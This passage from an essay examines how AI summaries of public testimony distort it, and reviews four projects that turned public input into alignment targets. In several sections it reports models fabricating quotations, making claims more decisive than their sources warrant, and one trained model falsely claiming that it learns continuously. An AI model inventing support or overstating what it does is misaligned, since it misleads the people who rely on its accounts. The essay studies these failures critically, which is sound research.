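These findings apply to testimony to different degrees, depending on the kind of generalization. Changing "was" to "is" matters in a clinical trial but rarely in a survey about opinions people still hold. Added recommendations are more of a problem. If someone says only that a chatbot got a dose wrong, "AI should not state doses" is the summarizer's proposal, although somebody has to openly take that step at some point to turn testimony into a principle. Missing quantities, the most common change in the study, carry over most directly. A summary omits them when it replaces "310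 of 1,000 people mentioned dosing" with "respondents worry about dosing".

The numbers probably don't transfer to testimony, because the models condensed one carefully written text at a time and even the newest dated from early 2025. But *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests a reason to expect something similar there. Two leading models interpreted statements that give no quantity more broadly than scientists may intend them. Survey answers are full of such statements, and someone who writes "chatbots give bad advice" may be thinking of only two bad answers. Laypeople also interpreted the statements differently from scientists, so human coders could make the same mistake.

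### Lost doubt and mixed feelings

Newer models still drop qualifications, at least when they write research reports. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) uses "smoothing" to mean drawing conclusions that are more decisive than their sources warrant. Its method extracts a report's main conclusions and searches the cited documents twice for each one, once for evidence that supports it and once for evidence that limits or contradicts it. A judging model then compares the conclusion with both sets of evidence and scores the smoothing from 1 to 5.

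On one set of research questions, 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions scored 3 or more, which the researchers consider materially misleading. The share was 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. These percentages are rough, because a person who scored a sample of 73 claims gave a 3 or more to only 62% of those the judge had flagged.

The systems also wrote mostly from search snippets. Sonnet 5 opened just 2% of the pages it cited, whereas a model summarizing a consultation normally gets the answers in full. A follow-up test is therefore more relevant, because Singha Roy and colleagues gave two of the models the complete documents:

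| What the model had | GPT-5.6 Luna, conclusions smoothed | Claude Sonnet 5, conclusions smoothed |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions on calibrating claims | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and the same instructions | 12% | 25% |

Instructions helped here, unlike in the tests with scientific papers. This may be because they told the models how to handle uncertain evidence rather than just to avoid mistakes, but the models were also much newer.

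The wording of the question mattered too. When the researchers asked which of two approaches looked more promising, the systems tended to pick one and drop the qualifications. If a developer asks a model whether respondents want AI companions, it may similarly drop the mixed feelings of someone who likes the company but hates that they like it. It would be better to ask how many people expressed both feelings.

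Another common fault was combining separately supported findings into a claim that no source had tested. A model summarizing testimony might read that 300 people want an AI to remember them and another 300 want it to forget what they say, and report that "respondents want an AI with a selective memory", though none of them may have asked for that.

Models can also make people sound milder than they are. In *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity* (2025), a model estimated psychiatric symptom scores from transcripts of interviews with people at risk of schizophrenia. In open interviews, it underestimated the total score by 10.4 points in English, 6.9 in Korean and 4.8 in Spanish. With a more structured interview, its average error was under 2.5 points in all three languages. An anxious person may never mention anxiety unless asked. Blunted affect, one of the symptoms the model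 underestimated in Spanish, shows mainly in the face and voice. If developers want to know how strongly people feel, interviewers should probably ask directly.

*DOCKET* found similar mildness when GPT-5 mini wrote its own comments on proposed US regulations. Only 5.1% of the model's claims opposed a proposal outright, compared with 30.4% of people's claims, and 4.5% were moral arguments, compared with 26.6% of people's. First-hand experience was almost absent from the model's comments, but it made up only 5.8% of people's claims. The model had not read people's comments, so these figures show what it writes when it has no opposition to report. It might fill the gaps in a vague answer in the same way. Researchers could test whether summaries also lose opposition by having a model summarize the human comments and counting the objections that remain.

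### Invented quotations

The clearest cases of invented support are quotations that nobody said. In September 2024, for *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence* (2025), Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues gave Microsoft Copilot five published health research datasets. In one prompt, they asked for a complete analysis of each dataset, with themes and supporting quotations. On average, they could not find 57.5% of Copilot's quotations in the data, even in part. The rate varied widely between datasets. Copilot also took most of its material from the first two or three pages.

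The original researchers' published analyses did better, but 14.8% of their quotations were untraceable too. Some of those may be genuine, because one team had made only 15 of its 54 interviews public.

De Paoli (2025), in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, blamed the test's design and repeated the test on one of the datasets, about parents with traits of borderline personality disorder. Copilot had given eight quotations for this dataset, seven fabricated and one altered. De Paoli had GPT-4o code one interview at a time, merge duplicate codes, and then group them into themes. This produced 273 quotations. De Paoli checked 21 and traced all 21 to the data.

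A sample of 21 contained no fabrications, but the true fabrication rate could still be as high as 13%. GPT-4o was already an old model by December 2025, though, so breaking the work into steps probably explains much of the improvement.

Four of the 21 quotations had words missing. In one, a practitioner complained that a therapy program never had childcare and added "that again is a basic". The model left out that remark and joined the words on either side. De Paoli reasonably compares this to the trimming researchers do when they write up results, but this cut removed the words that showed how strongly the speaker felt.

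Developers should routinely search the transcripts for each quotation, which is easy to do. The search won't catch a genuine quotation attached to a claim it doesn't support, or an invented reason that appears without quotation marks. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) points out that people more often add outside information to summaries deliberately, as context, while models more often fabricate it. But even true context can mislead in a summary of testimony. If an analyst adds that Ines's local surgery closes at six, readers may think she said so.

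### Speech that isn't literal

When Ines says "Wonderful, so that's my doctor now", an accurate summary has to report roughly the opposite of her words. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested this sort of interpretation on eight interviews with mathematics teachers, divided into 712 excerpts. Five models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the full conversation and wrote one sentence per excerpt on what the speaker was trying to express. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scored all the sentences, and three trained people each scored the same sample of 60.

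On a five-point scale, people gave the five models' sentences average ratings of 4.1 to 4.9 for clarity, but only 3.0 to 3.5 for preserving nuance. A reader who sees only a clear summary may not suspect that anything is missing.

The judge's scores for interpretations were sometimes the opposite of people's ratings. For "oh my god, that's a lot", one model wrote that the interviewer was astonished. People rated this 4.89 overall, but the judge gave it only 2 for faithfulness because it added information "not explicitly stated". Another model turned "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay" into a claim that the speaker was describing extensive experience as an educator. The judge gave that 5 for faithfulness, while people rated it 2.22.

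A developer who used this judge to check summaries might reject a correct reading of Ines's sarcasm and accept a literal one. Missing an indirect meaning can be serious. OpenAI's automated process for handling public input missed indirect signs of suicidal intent, as the next section explains.

The scoring rules are partly at fault because they defined faithfulness as staying within the text provided. A newer judge with instructions about tone might do much better. People also found the task hard. A single rater's scores had a reliability of only about 0.5, where 1 is perfect, though averaging three raters' scores raised it to between 0.74 and 0.78.

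Han and colleagues suggest using a judge to eliminate weak models and then having people choose among the rest. That seems sensible, but their evidence for it is thin. The judge and the people agreed on the two weakest of the five models, but one of those, Gemini 2.5 Pro, often stopped mid-sentence, which a much simpler check would catch.

### Answers in translation

Anthropic's large interview study covered 70 languages, and tone is easy to lose in translation. Leading models now translate formal documents well. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 on 22 medical documents in eight languages. All four scored above 0.92 on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. Their scores were not significantly lower for Tagalog and Haitian Creole, which have relatively little training text,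 than for languages such as Spanish and Chinese. But a similarity score can stay high when "never" becomes "rarely", and medical documents contain little sarcasm.

Languages with even less training text may still cause trouble. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), a model judged other models' answers both in the original language and in English translation. The scores were close for most languages but differed somewhat for Zulu.

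Everyday speech is harder to translate than documents. *RealityTest* (2026) used machine translation for its survey materials, and one author who spoke fluent French noticed that early versions were losing their conversational tone. Participants later rated the scenarios as clear in every language, but those ratings wouldn't reveal lost tone, since a stiff sentence can still be clear. The translated materials were questions, but respondents' answers could lose their tone in the same way.

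In the psychiatric study, the model read Spanish and Korean transcripts without translation and understated symptoms less than it did in English. Skipping translation may therefore be reasonable, although the Spanish and Korean samples were smaller.

In *FAIR* (2025), an interview study about programming competitions, GPT-4o translated the answers and bilingual researchers reviewed the translations. Coders could also consult the original wording of key excerpts. These checks are good practice and would have helped with the Rohingya interviews, which were translated twice. But the *FAIR* researchers then rewrote the quotations in their own academic English, which removes a speaker's tone even if the translation was good.

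### Whether a correct reading exists

All these tests assume that an answer has a meaning that a summary can get right or wrong. Some qualitative researchers think this misunderstands interpretation. Jowsey, Braun and colleagues (2025) wrote *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research* on behalf of 419 researchers from 32 countries. Their main concern is reflexive thematic analysis, in which researchers treat their own perspective as part of the analysis and examine how it shapes the themes. They argue that only a person can do this, because a model has no perspective of its own to examine.

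*Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI's Contributions* (Cotter, De and Kumar, 2026) makes a related argument about Anthropic's interviews, that meaning comes partly from the relationship between interviewer and interviewee. Someone who grew up poor, for example, may talk more freely about debt to an interviewer with a similar background, and their shared experience helps the interviewer understand the answers. A different interviewer would have had a different conversation with Ines and might reasonably have understood her differently. If so, there is no single correct summary of Ines for a model to match.

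Some readings of testimony are wrong even when people disagree about which reading is best. Two sensitive interviewers might differ over whether Ines's last remark is bitter or amused, but neither could reasonably report that she wants a machine to choose her doses. The critics accept this in practice. Cotter and colleagues want researchers to represent participants "as faithfully as possible". Jowsey, the open letter's lead author, also led the Copilot study, which counted quotations as fabricated if they weren't in the data.

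Ines can also say whether a summary captures what she meant (a later section covers how to ask). She can be wrong, because people forget what they meant, change their minds or prefer a flattering version. But if she says "I never meant that", a developer has good reason to discard the summary, whichever theory of interpretation is correct.

Human teams also have to condense. A team that turns hundreds of interviews into ten themes leaves out nearly everything, and someone who reads only the themes has no relationship with any of the speakers. This is a reason not to demand perfection from models, but human and machine summaries still aren't equivalent, because a researcher who sat with Ines heard her voice and can explain why she seemed weary.

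Other qualitative researchers also reject a complete ban. In *Beyond Binary Positions*, Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026) call for critical use. Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer argue in *Should Generative AI be Used in Reflexive Qualitative Research?* that language models suit interpretive work because they take account of context. In *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, Greenhalgh shares the letter's concerns about meaning but distinguishes analysis led by AI from analysis led by people.

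De Paoli would set aside whether a model understands anything and ask whether a person and a model working together can produce results close enough to a human analyst's. Researchers can test that, but a match won't satisfy someone who regards the human analysis as one of several possible readings.

A model's reading can also be useful when people disagree with it. Goh (2026), in *Qualitative researchers' AI rejection is based on identity, not reason*, describes a study of classroom discussions in which a model counted a student's personal story as evidence for an argument. The human analysts had dismissed the story, and the disagreement made them reconsider what counts as reasoning. The analysts still decided what to do about the disagreement. Goh runs a company that sells AI tools for this kind of research, so the choice of example isn't neutral.

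The objection still applies when an answer has several defensible readings, because an alignment target usually has room for only one. A researcher who picks a reading can explain the choice and say what background might have influenced it. A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its choice. It may also interpret thousands of similar answers the same way, whereas different human teams would probably vary. Developers can reduce the problem by testing for fidelity to rule out wrong readings, and by recording the defensible ones together.

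Whether Ines was bitter or amused doesn't matter for a rule about doses, but it might matter for a rule about whether AI should encourage people to treat it as their doctor. A person should look at that part of her answer before anyone drafts that rule.

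## Projects that turned public testimony into guidance for AI models

Four projects have at least partly turned what members of the public said or preferred into an alignment target. They differed greatly in how much of the work they did with language models, and only one asked each person whether the model's interpretation of them was correct.

| Project | What people supplied | What a language model condensed | What staff decided | What reached training | Whether participants checked it |
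|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI (2023) | Statements and votes | Nothing | Which statements to keep, merge and reword | 75 principles, in an experimental model | No check reported |
| OpenAI's collective alignment project (2025) | Rankings, reasons and rubrics | Disagreements with the Model Spec, into proposed rules | Which proposals to adopt | Edits to the Model Spec, which guides training | No |
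| Moral graph elicitation (2024) | Conversations, then judgments about values | Each person's value | The questions and the method | Nothing | Yes, each person's own value |
| Anthropic's interviews (2025) | Interviews | Categories, counts and quotations | How to interpret the results | No direct target | No check reported |

### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public participation in technology, ran Collective Constitutional AI in 2023. People did all the condensing of the public's statements by hand, so the project gives some idea of what is lost when careful humans summarize testimony.

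Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. They screened out people who hadn't recently come across generative AI, because pilots without that filter had attracted spam. Participants used Polis, a website where people write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes each, so most people never saw most of the statements.

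Staff removed some statements, such as "The AI should report illegal activity", because a constitution couldn't put them into effect. Removing that one was reasonable, but anyone who reads only the constitution would conclude that nobody had asked for such reporting.

To rank the rest, software sorted the voters into two groups according to how they had voted, then multiplied the groups' levels of agreement:

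score = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

The cut-off came out at 0.723, so a statement that both groups liked equally needed about 85% support in each. Multiplying the two groups' support rates protects a small group from the majority. Suppose group A contains 80% of the voters, and 95% of group A but only 70% of group B like a statement. Overall support is 90%, but the score is 0.67, so the statement fails.

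The scoring gives much less help to a small group that wants to add a statement. If everyone in group B supports a statement but only 40% of group A does, the statement scores 0.40. No statement with less than 72% support overall could pass, so views held by a minority of participants could not reach the model, however well the staff understood them.

The constitution also leaves out questions on which participants disagreed. They voted on one statement that AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights, and on another that it should put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Neither passed, so the constitution contains nothing on the question.

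Ines's rule about doses might not have passed either. Staff supplied 21 example statements to start the voting, including one that the AI shouldn't act as if it were giving official medical or legal advice. The public constitution has no such principle, but Anthropic's own constitution at the time included an instruction not to offer medical advice.

### What the editors changed

Huang and colleagues published their merged statements alongside the originals, so readers can trace some of the originals to the wording the model trained on.

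| What a participant wrote | What reached the model | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| "AI should only be used as a tool for good" | "Choose the response that is most oriented towards the good" | A limit on the people who use AI became an instruction to the AI |
| "The AI should always identify itself as AI immediately" | Choose the response that "most identifies" that it comes from an AI | "Always" and "immediately" are gone |
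| The AI should "show concern for all but not try to inject its opinion" | Choose the response that most closely sticks to facts rather than opinion | The concern for all is gone |

The editors worked independently, resolved their disagreements and tried to change as little as possible, but they still weakened firm statements and altered meanings in much the same ways models do. So a developer comparing a machine summary with a human one should not assume that the human one is more faithful.

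Merging similar statements only partly stopped popular ideas from counting several times. Five of the 75 final principles still mention honesty or truthfulness. If training sampled the principles evenly, those five would be used in about one comparison in 15, while the single principle on accessibility for disabled people would be used in one in 75. This ratio did not come from the votes, which measured how many people agreed with a statement, not how important they thought it was compared with the others.

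### What the trained model did

Anthropic then trained two models by the constitutional method described earlier, one with the public constitution and one with Anthropic's own. Everything else, including the training prompts and the random seeds, was the same.

The two models did about equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics. The public model showed less bias in all nine categories of BBQ, a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information to answer. Disability was among the categories with the larger improvements, which fits the principle on accessibility.

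This is decent evidence that the constitution changed the model, but weaker evidence that the public's particular wishes did, because the two constitutions also differed in length and style. The public one mostly encourages good behavior, while Anthropic's mostly discourages bad behavior, and that difference alone might affect a bias score. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly measure whether either model followed its principles.

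Human raters saw little difference. They found the two models about equally helpful, and they preferred Anthropic's version for harmlessness by 22 Elo points, which means it would win about 53% of comparisons. (The paper's table labels this row "harmfulness", which would reverse the result, but the text describes it as harmlessness.)

Although the model was trained on public input, its answers to opinion-poll questions resembled Americans' answers slightly less than the other model's did, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every group from very liberal to very conservative. This is probably because participants had asked for impartiality, so the model declined to give an opinion more often, while people who answer polls seldom decline. The constitution recorded only what participants wanted an AI to say about politics, not their own political views.

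Two of the published conversations suggest that the public model interpreted some principles in ways the people who proposed them may not have intended. One principle reads "Choose the response that is least scary". When someone asked for a very scary story about death, the public model refused, and the other model wrote one. Whoever proposed that principle was probably worried about AI itself being frightening and didn't mean to rule out scary stories.

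Another principle favors the response that "most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement". When asked whether it could learn new things, the public model replied that it was designed to learn continuously and grew smarter with more data. The other model answered, more accurately, that it couldn't learn from new experiences. A participant's hope that AI would improve had become a reason for the public model to claim that it was already improving. Huang and colleagues count both conversations as signs that the model's behavior matched its constitution, and it did match the literal wording.

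Participants could easily have caught such misreadings, but the paper doesn't describe them reviewing the merged principles or trying the model. They also voted without seeing examples of model behavior, though the researchers later thought examples would have helped.

The public model was an experiment, and Anthropic didn't release it as a product. But according to the 2024 model card for Claude 3, Anthropic added a principle from this project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution behind its commercial models. Anthropic replaced that constitution, which was still a list of principles, in January 2026.

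### OpenAI's Model Spec Ranker

OpenAI's participants evaluated responses to prompts rather than writing or reading rules. Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on which reasonable people might disagree. For each prompt, they ranked four responses, explained the ranking, scored some prewritten rubric items and wrote their own. Three of the responses were meant to cover a realistic range of opinions, and the fourth came from GPT-4o. Participants lived in 19 countries and had to be able to read English, but they could explain their choices in their native language.

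OpenAI built the Model Spec Ranker to test whether its Model Spec already called for the responses that people liked. The ranker is a reasoning model that reads the Spec and ranks the same four responses by how well they follow it. With GPT-5 Thinking as the ranker, people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

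If the 80% figure counts pairs of responses, random rankings would score 50%, and a typical participant would disagree with the ranker on about one of the six pairs in each set of four. The figure is still hard to judge because the announcement doesn't report how often participants agreed with one another. If two participants typically agreed on 75% of pairs, 80% would be close to the best any single document could achieve, but if they agreed on 95%, the Spec would be missing a lot.

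The ranker may also agree with people for reasons that have little to do with the Spec. OpenAI notes that the model was already trained on human preference data, which probably affects how it interprets the rules. A simple test would be to rerun the ranker without the relevant part of the Spec. If agreement stayed near 80%, most of it would be due to what the ranker had already learned about people's preferences, and the result would be weak evidence about the Spec's text.

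### Two ways to infer a rule

OpenAI then looked at the largest gaps between people and the ranker, and tried two methods of turning them into changes to the Spec.

In the automated method, a reasoning model analyzed the rankings and the written reasons, proposed new wording, and tested it by giving the revised Spec to the ranker. It kept the proposals that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. One version read conversations in large batches to find broad patterns, and another read them one at a time to find subtle ones. Both produced many of the same proposals.

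In the other method, a researcher read the material as a whole and proposed changes. A reasoning model then classified people's written reasons as supporting the idea behind each change, contradicting it or being unrelated to it.

OpenAI gives the example of a conversation where the researcher inferred that people would want the model to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this.

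Suppose, for example, that a user asks an ordinary question in a way that would worry a careful reader, and participants prefer the response that gently asks how the user is. Many might explain their choice only by writing that the response was "kinder". A model summarizing these reasons could easily propose a rule about warmth. A researcher who also reads the conversation can see that the kindness was a response to the worrying way the user asked.

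One example doesn't show how often either method fails, and OpenAI published no count of failures. A researcher can also read too much into people's answers, and the check on the researcher's proposals might not reveal it. For example, if most participants wrote nothing about suicide, the checking model would find few reasons that supported or contradicted the rule.

The automated method has a different weakness. A proposal succeeds when it changes one model's rankings, so its wording may work only on that model. OpenAI warns that results can change when a different model is used. A person reading the same sentence, or a later model training on it, might also interpret it differently. The method's advantage is scale, since a researcher can't read hundreds of thousands of rankings.

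I would trust neither method alone with a sensitive topic.

OpenAI says that judging whether the reasons people gave about single conversations justify a general rule is "not an exact science", and that the only real way to find out is to ask people about the proposed change and its effects on the model. It didn't do this for the final proposals, and it lists this among the project's limitations.

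### From proposals to the Model Spec

The proposals then went through OpenAI's internal reviews, where researchers kept revising them by hand. Some clarified wording where the Spec already agreed with participants but was unclear. Others would have changed a principle. OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed some, and rejected some on principle or as infeasible. It was less willing to change rules near the top of the Spec's hierarchy.

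Reviewers also considered risks that participants had no reason to think about. Someone ranking four responses to a political request isn't considering what happens if a campaign sends the same request a million times. OpenAI makes a similar point about erotica, which participants judged without weighing children's safety or emotional reliance. These are good reasons to depart from participants' preferences, but they mean that a difference between the Spec and the testimony could be a deliberate decision or a misreading by a model or researcher, and the finished text doesn't show which.

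A change adopted into the Model Spec affects models only indirectly. In *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), OpenAI said it planned to use the document as guidelines for researchers and for the human trainers whose feedback shapes its models, and to explore whether models could learn from it directly. The collective alignment announcement does not report any test of whether models behaved differently after the changes.

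In October 2026 OpenAI also reorganized the Spec around five broad values and retired much of its detailed guidance on style, as it explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. No one appears to have traced the public's 2025 changes into the new version. Comparing the two texts would only partly show whether those changes survive, because a broader value, such as honesty and transparency, can still cover a specific sentence that was removed. Giving the original prompts to current models and asking people to rank the new responses would be more informative. OpenAI released the dataset, so outsiders could try this.

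### Moral graph elicitation

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) let people correct the machine's account of their views before it combined those views with anyone else's. They tested the method with about 500 Americans, using three deliberately divisive prompts, including one about abortion advice.

Each participant talks with a chatbot about how an AI should respond to a prompt. The chatbot tries to get past slogans to what the person thinks deserves attention in that situation. It then drafts a short "values card", which the person can accept or ask it to change. Ines's card might say that the AI should consider who is likely to obey it without question and whether they have anyone else to ask. That would preserve her prohibition, her exception and the reason for both.

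The system then merges cards that express the same value. For pairs of related values, a model writes a short story about someone who moves from one value to the other, and participants judge whether that person has become wiser. Each link in the moral graph records that participants judged one value wiser than another in a given context. Values that win many of these comparisons rank highest.

In Klingefjord and colleagues' method, a view held by few people can rank highly if others find it wise when they see it. The vote in Collective Constitutional AI didn't allow this. Klingefjord and colleagues report that values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked at the top, although no one had designated these people as experts.

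About 89% of participants felt well represented by the process, and a similar share thought the final graph was fair even if their own value hadn't won. These figures are encouraging, but they measure satisfaction rather than accuracy. People may approve a card because it expresses their view more elegantly than they did, or because correcting a chatbot takes effort, much as reviewers left most of Consult's labels unchanged. A better test would show people several cards, including one with a plausible mistake, and count how many choose the right one.

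The confirmation also covers only the first step. A model then decides which cards are the same and writes the stories that people vote on, and a slanted story could make either value look wiser. The paper doesn't train a model on the graph, so we don't know whether the detail in the cards would survive training.

### Anthropic's interviews with 80,508 people

Anthropic gave more of the work to a model than the other projects did. Claude conducted the interviews, sorted the answers and picked representative quotations. A small team of researchers analyzed the results. Staff also reviewed the quotations chosen for publication. Anthropic says this review was meant to remove identifying details, and doesn't mention checking whether the quotations were typical.

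*Compacting*, an essay that quotes the study's appendix, reports that Anthropic interviewed 112,846 people and discarded about 32,000 interviews (nearly 29%) before the analysis as "spammy, unserious, or extremely minimal". Removing spam improves the results, but "extremely minimal" could also describe interviews with people who type slowly, dislike writing or have little to complain about. If such people hold different views, the filter would skew every percentage calculated from the remaining interviews. Another essay, *What do you want from AI?*, reports from the appendix that 97.6% of answers about people's main wish were substantive, compared with 88.1% of answers about their concerns.

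A clustering program produced the categories by grouping similar answers. The appendix describes the classifiers as "hand-validated", which presumably means that people compared some of Claude's labels with their own. Neither Anthropic's article nor the two essays give a figure for how often the labels matched, and none has turned up elsewhere. Without one, nobody outside the company can tell how far off the published percentages might be.

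For a separate 2025 study of emotional conversations with Claude, Anthropic reported that human raters and Claude agreed between 84.3% and 93.9% of the time, depending on the label. Those figures don't apply to the interviews, which used different labels and covered 70 languages. They are also raw agreement rates, which are inflated for rare labels.

In the pilot study with 1,250 professionals, about 97% of participants felt that the conversation had captured their thoughts accurately. This suggests that the interviewer worked well, but participants gave the rating before anyone had coded their answers, so it doesn't measure the accuracy of the labels.

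### How the labels affected the results

Anthropic counted worries about unreliable AI in two ways, and the published results roughly indicate how much a label's definition matters. One classifier looked at people's answers when the interviewer asked what they feared, and found this worry in 26.7% of interviews. Another searched the whole interview for people who said that unreliability got in the way of good decisions, and found them in 37%. Both figures could be right, since a person might complain early on about invented citations and later name job losses as their fear. But the ten-point gap is about 60 times the usual standard error for a sample of this size, and a drafter who saw only one figure would not know that the other definition gave a different result.

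Recording a single main wish per person matters at least as much. Only 9.4% of interviewees were labeled "societal transformation", the category that includes curing diseases. In a separate survey in late 2025, Anthropic asked 51,993 Americans to choose three hopes from a list of 17, and 48% chose curing disease. The results aren't directly comparable, because the interviewees were Claude users around the world, the survey represents Americans in general, and the interviewer asked what AI could do "for you". Still, a good deal of the gap probably comes from counting one hope per person instead of three.

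Anthropic dealt with mixed feelings more carefully, by identifying five pairs of benefits and harms, such as emotional support and emotional dependence, and measuring how often both appeared in the same interview. People who valued emotional support were about three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it. Two separate percentages would not have shown this link. Someone drafting guidance who knows about it might write a rule about how to offer support instead of one that simply encourages or forbids it.

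Long interviews could inflate these figures because they give a classifier more chances to find both sides. The interview's structure could also inflate them, since the interviewer asked about hopes first and then about what might run counter to them. Anthropic replies that the structure would have affected all five pairs about equally, whereas the link's strength ranged from 1.6 to 3 times the baseline. This answers part of the objection, but the figures could still be somewhat inflated overall.

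### Reusing the interviews for new questions

In April 2026 Anthropic used the same interviews to study jobs in *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI*. Claude inferred people's occupations and career stages, whether AI threatened their own jobs, and how much more productive it had made them. The interviewer hadn't asked directly about many of these things. Claude could infer a career stage for only about half of the respondents, and 42% gave no clear indication of whether AI had made them more productive.

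The published examples show that this takes a lot of judgment. On a scale where 1 means less productive and 2 means no change, Claude gave a 2 to someone who said AI had helped them fix code on a website, but only after several attempts. That person might well have said they were better off, since they might not have fixed the code without help. Anthropic warns that such inferences could be wrong and recommends confirming the findings with surveys that ask about these topics directly.

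The same caution would apply to a developer who searched old interviews for views on a new rule. An interviewee who never mentioned medical advice hasn't approved of it, but a model asked to infer their opinion may report one anyway.

### What Anthropic does with the results

Anthropic says the interviews inform how it builds Claude, and that they reinforced existing work and raised new questions. It planned a further study of whether Claude improves people's wellbeing over time. None of this makes the interviews an alignment target, and Anthropic hasn't published a principle or reward derived from them.

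The terms for the December 2025 interviews would allow a more direct use, because they permit Anthropic to use the responses to "improve our models and services" as well as for research. Anthropic could therefore have trained on the responses without publishing a target, but the terms aren't evidence that it did.

Participants could read the results along with everyone else. One participant, who wrote *anthropic research subject #80,508*, thought the finding about mixed hopes and fears more or less matched their own feelings. For interviews after March 23, 2026, Anthropic says it may email participants the published findings and combine their answers with summaries of how they use Claude.

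Ines could learn from an email like this that about 27% of people worried about unreliable AI, but not whether Claude had counted her among them or which of her hopes it had recorded as the main one.

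## How summarization errors carry into the training target

A mistake in a summary changes a model's behavior only if it survives the later steps, in which people or models apply cut-offs, condense the text again, settle on a rule and train on it. Any of these steps can enlarge the mistake or remove it. Researchers have tested several of the steps separately, mostly using people's choices between responses. Much of the argument about testimony itself still relies on arithmetic and reasoning.

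### Cut-offs

Suppose 8% of respondents share Ines's exception for people who can't reach a doctor, and a team shows its drafters only views with an observed share of at least 7%. The coding model finds 70% of the people who hold the view and wrongly adds 1% of everyone else. The observed share is 0.7 × 8% + 0.01 × 92%, or about 6.5%, so an undercount of about 1.5 percentage points keeps the drafters from seeing the exception at all. They would have seen it if the model had found 77% of the people who hold it.

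With 1,000 respondents, a view held by 8% of the population would fall below the line about 12% of the time just because of who happened to respond, even if every response were coded correctly. The model's errors raise that to about 73%.

Cut-offs can also make errors harmless. At the same error rates, a view that 30% of people hold is measured at 21.7% and still passes easily. If the drafters get a list of views without counts, that view appears just as it would have with perfect coding. The errors do their damage to views near the cut-off, whatever cut-off the team chooses.

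### Condensing the text several times

If a view has a 0.8 probability of surviving each round of condensing, it survives three rounds about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). This calculation assumes that every view is equally likely to be dropped, which is probably wrong.

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, had Gemini 3.0 Flash pass texts along chains of 100 relays, with an instruction at each relay to share the important parts with the next AI agent. One text was an invented news article containing 26 facts, of which an average of 8.8 reached the end. Most of the losses came in the first 20 relays, after which the text was fairly stable. The name of the city always survived, but half of the hedges were gone after one relay.

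Another text described three perspectives on how organizations should handle personal data, and an average of only 0.91 perspectives remained at the end. The researchers counted a perspective as present if at least two of its keywords appeared, so the count may miss some that survived in other words. They also relayed ten texts that ranged from very tentative to very assertive. The tentative texts became firmer and the assertive ones milder, until nearly all the differences disappeared. After enough rounds, Ines's "never" and someone else's "I'd be a bit careful" might sound much the same.

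A real pipeline has perhaps three or four rounds, each with a different task, so the final figures don't apply to it. But the early losses are large enough that a short chain gives little protection. Suppose half the views survive each round with probability 0.95 and the other, more fragile half with probability 0.65, which still averages 0.8 in the first round. After three rounds, 57% of all views remain, but only 27% of the fragile ones. Exceptions and doubts are probably in the fragile half.

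Ghafouri and Ferrara also asked the model to rewrite the final text of each chain for a human reader, but this recovered almost none of what had been lost. Someone has to go back to the original answers to restore what an earlier round dropped. A reviewer may see no reason to do this, because people who read the relayed texts found them more credible and polished than the originals, even though they remembered fewer of the facts.

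### One default for everyone

A developer may set a model's default behavior to whatever the largest group of respondents wants. Suppose 1,000 people say what an AI should do when someone asks for a drug dose. Of these, 360 want it to refuse, 330 want it to give the dose with a warning, and 310 want it to ask about the person's situation first. If the model that sorts the answers wrongly labels 60 of the "refuse" answers as "ask first", then "ask first" wins with 370. The error affects 6% of the answers but changes the default for every user. The same error would not have changed the default if "refuse" had led by 30 percentage points.

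Choosing the wrong winner does less harm when people would accept several answers. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians whether AI responses to 107 prompts on locally sensitive subjects were acceptable. Each prompt had three responses, and three people rated each response. For 79% of the prompts, at least two responses had majority support, so a method that keeps only the top response would discard at least one that most raters accepted.

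The researchers attribute this to coexisting cultural and historical points of view. That may be right for some prompts, but the 79% isn't evidence for it. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had accepted that share at random, about 80% of prompts would have shown the same pattern. The study also didn't train a reward model.

A minor technical choice can determine which response wins. Response A ranked first on 57 prompts and response B on 36, although B received slightly more acceptances overall. Ties are common with three raters, and A probably won most of them because of how the researchers broke them.

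OpenAI acknowledged that no single default will satisfy everyone and suggested future work could define several defaults for different values. That would make a narrow miscount less important, as long as smaller groups also get a default.

### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Suppose a model scores how firmly each person holds a view, from 1 to 5. If its scores are typically off by a point in either direction, the average over 1,000 people is off by only about 0.03 points. If it also scores everyone half a point too low, the average is half a point too low no matter how many people answer.

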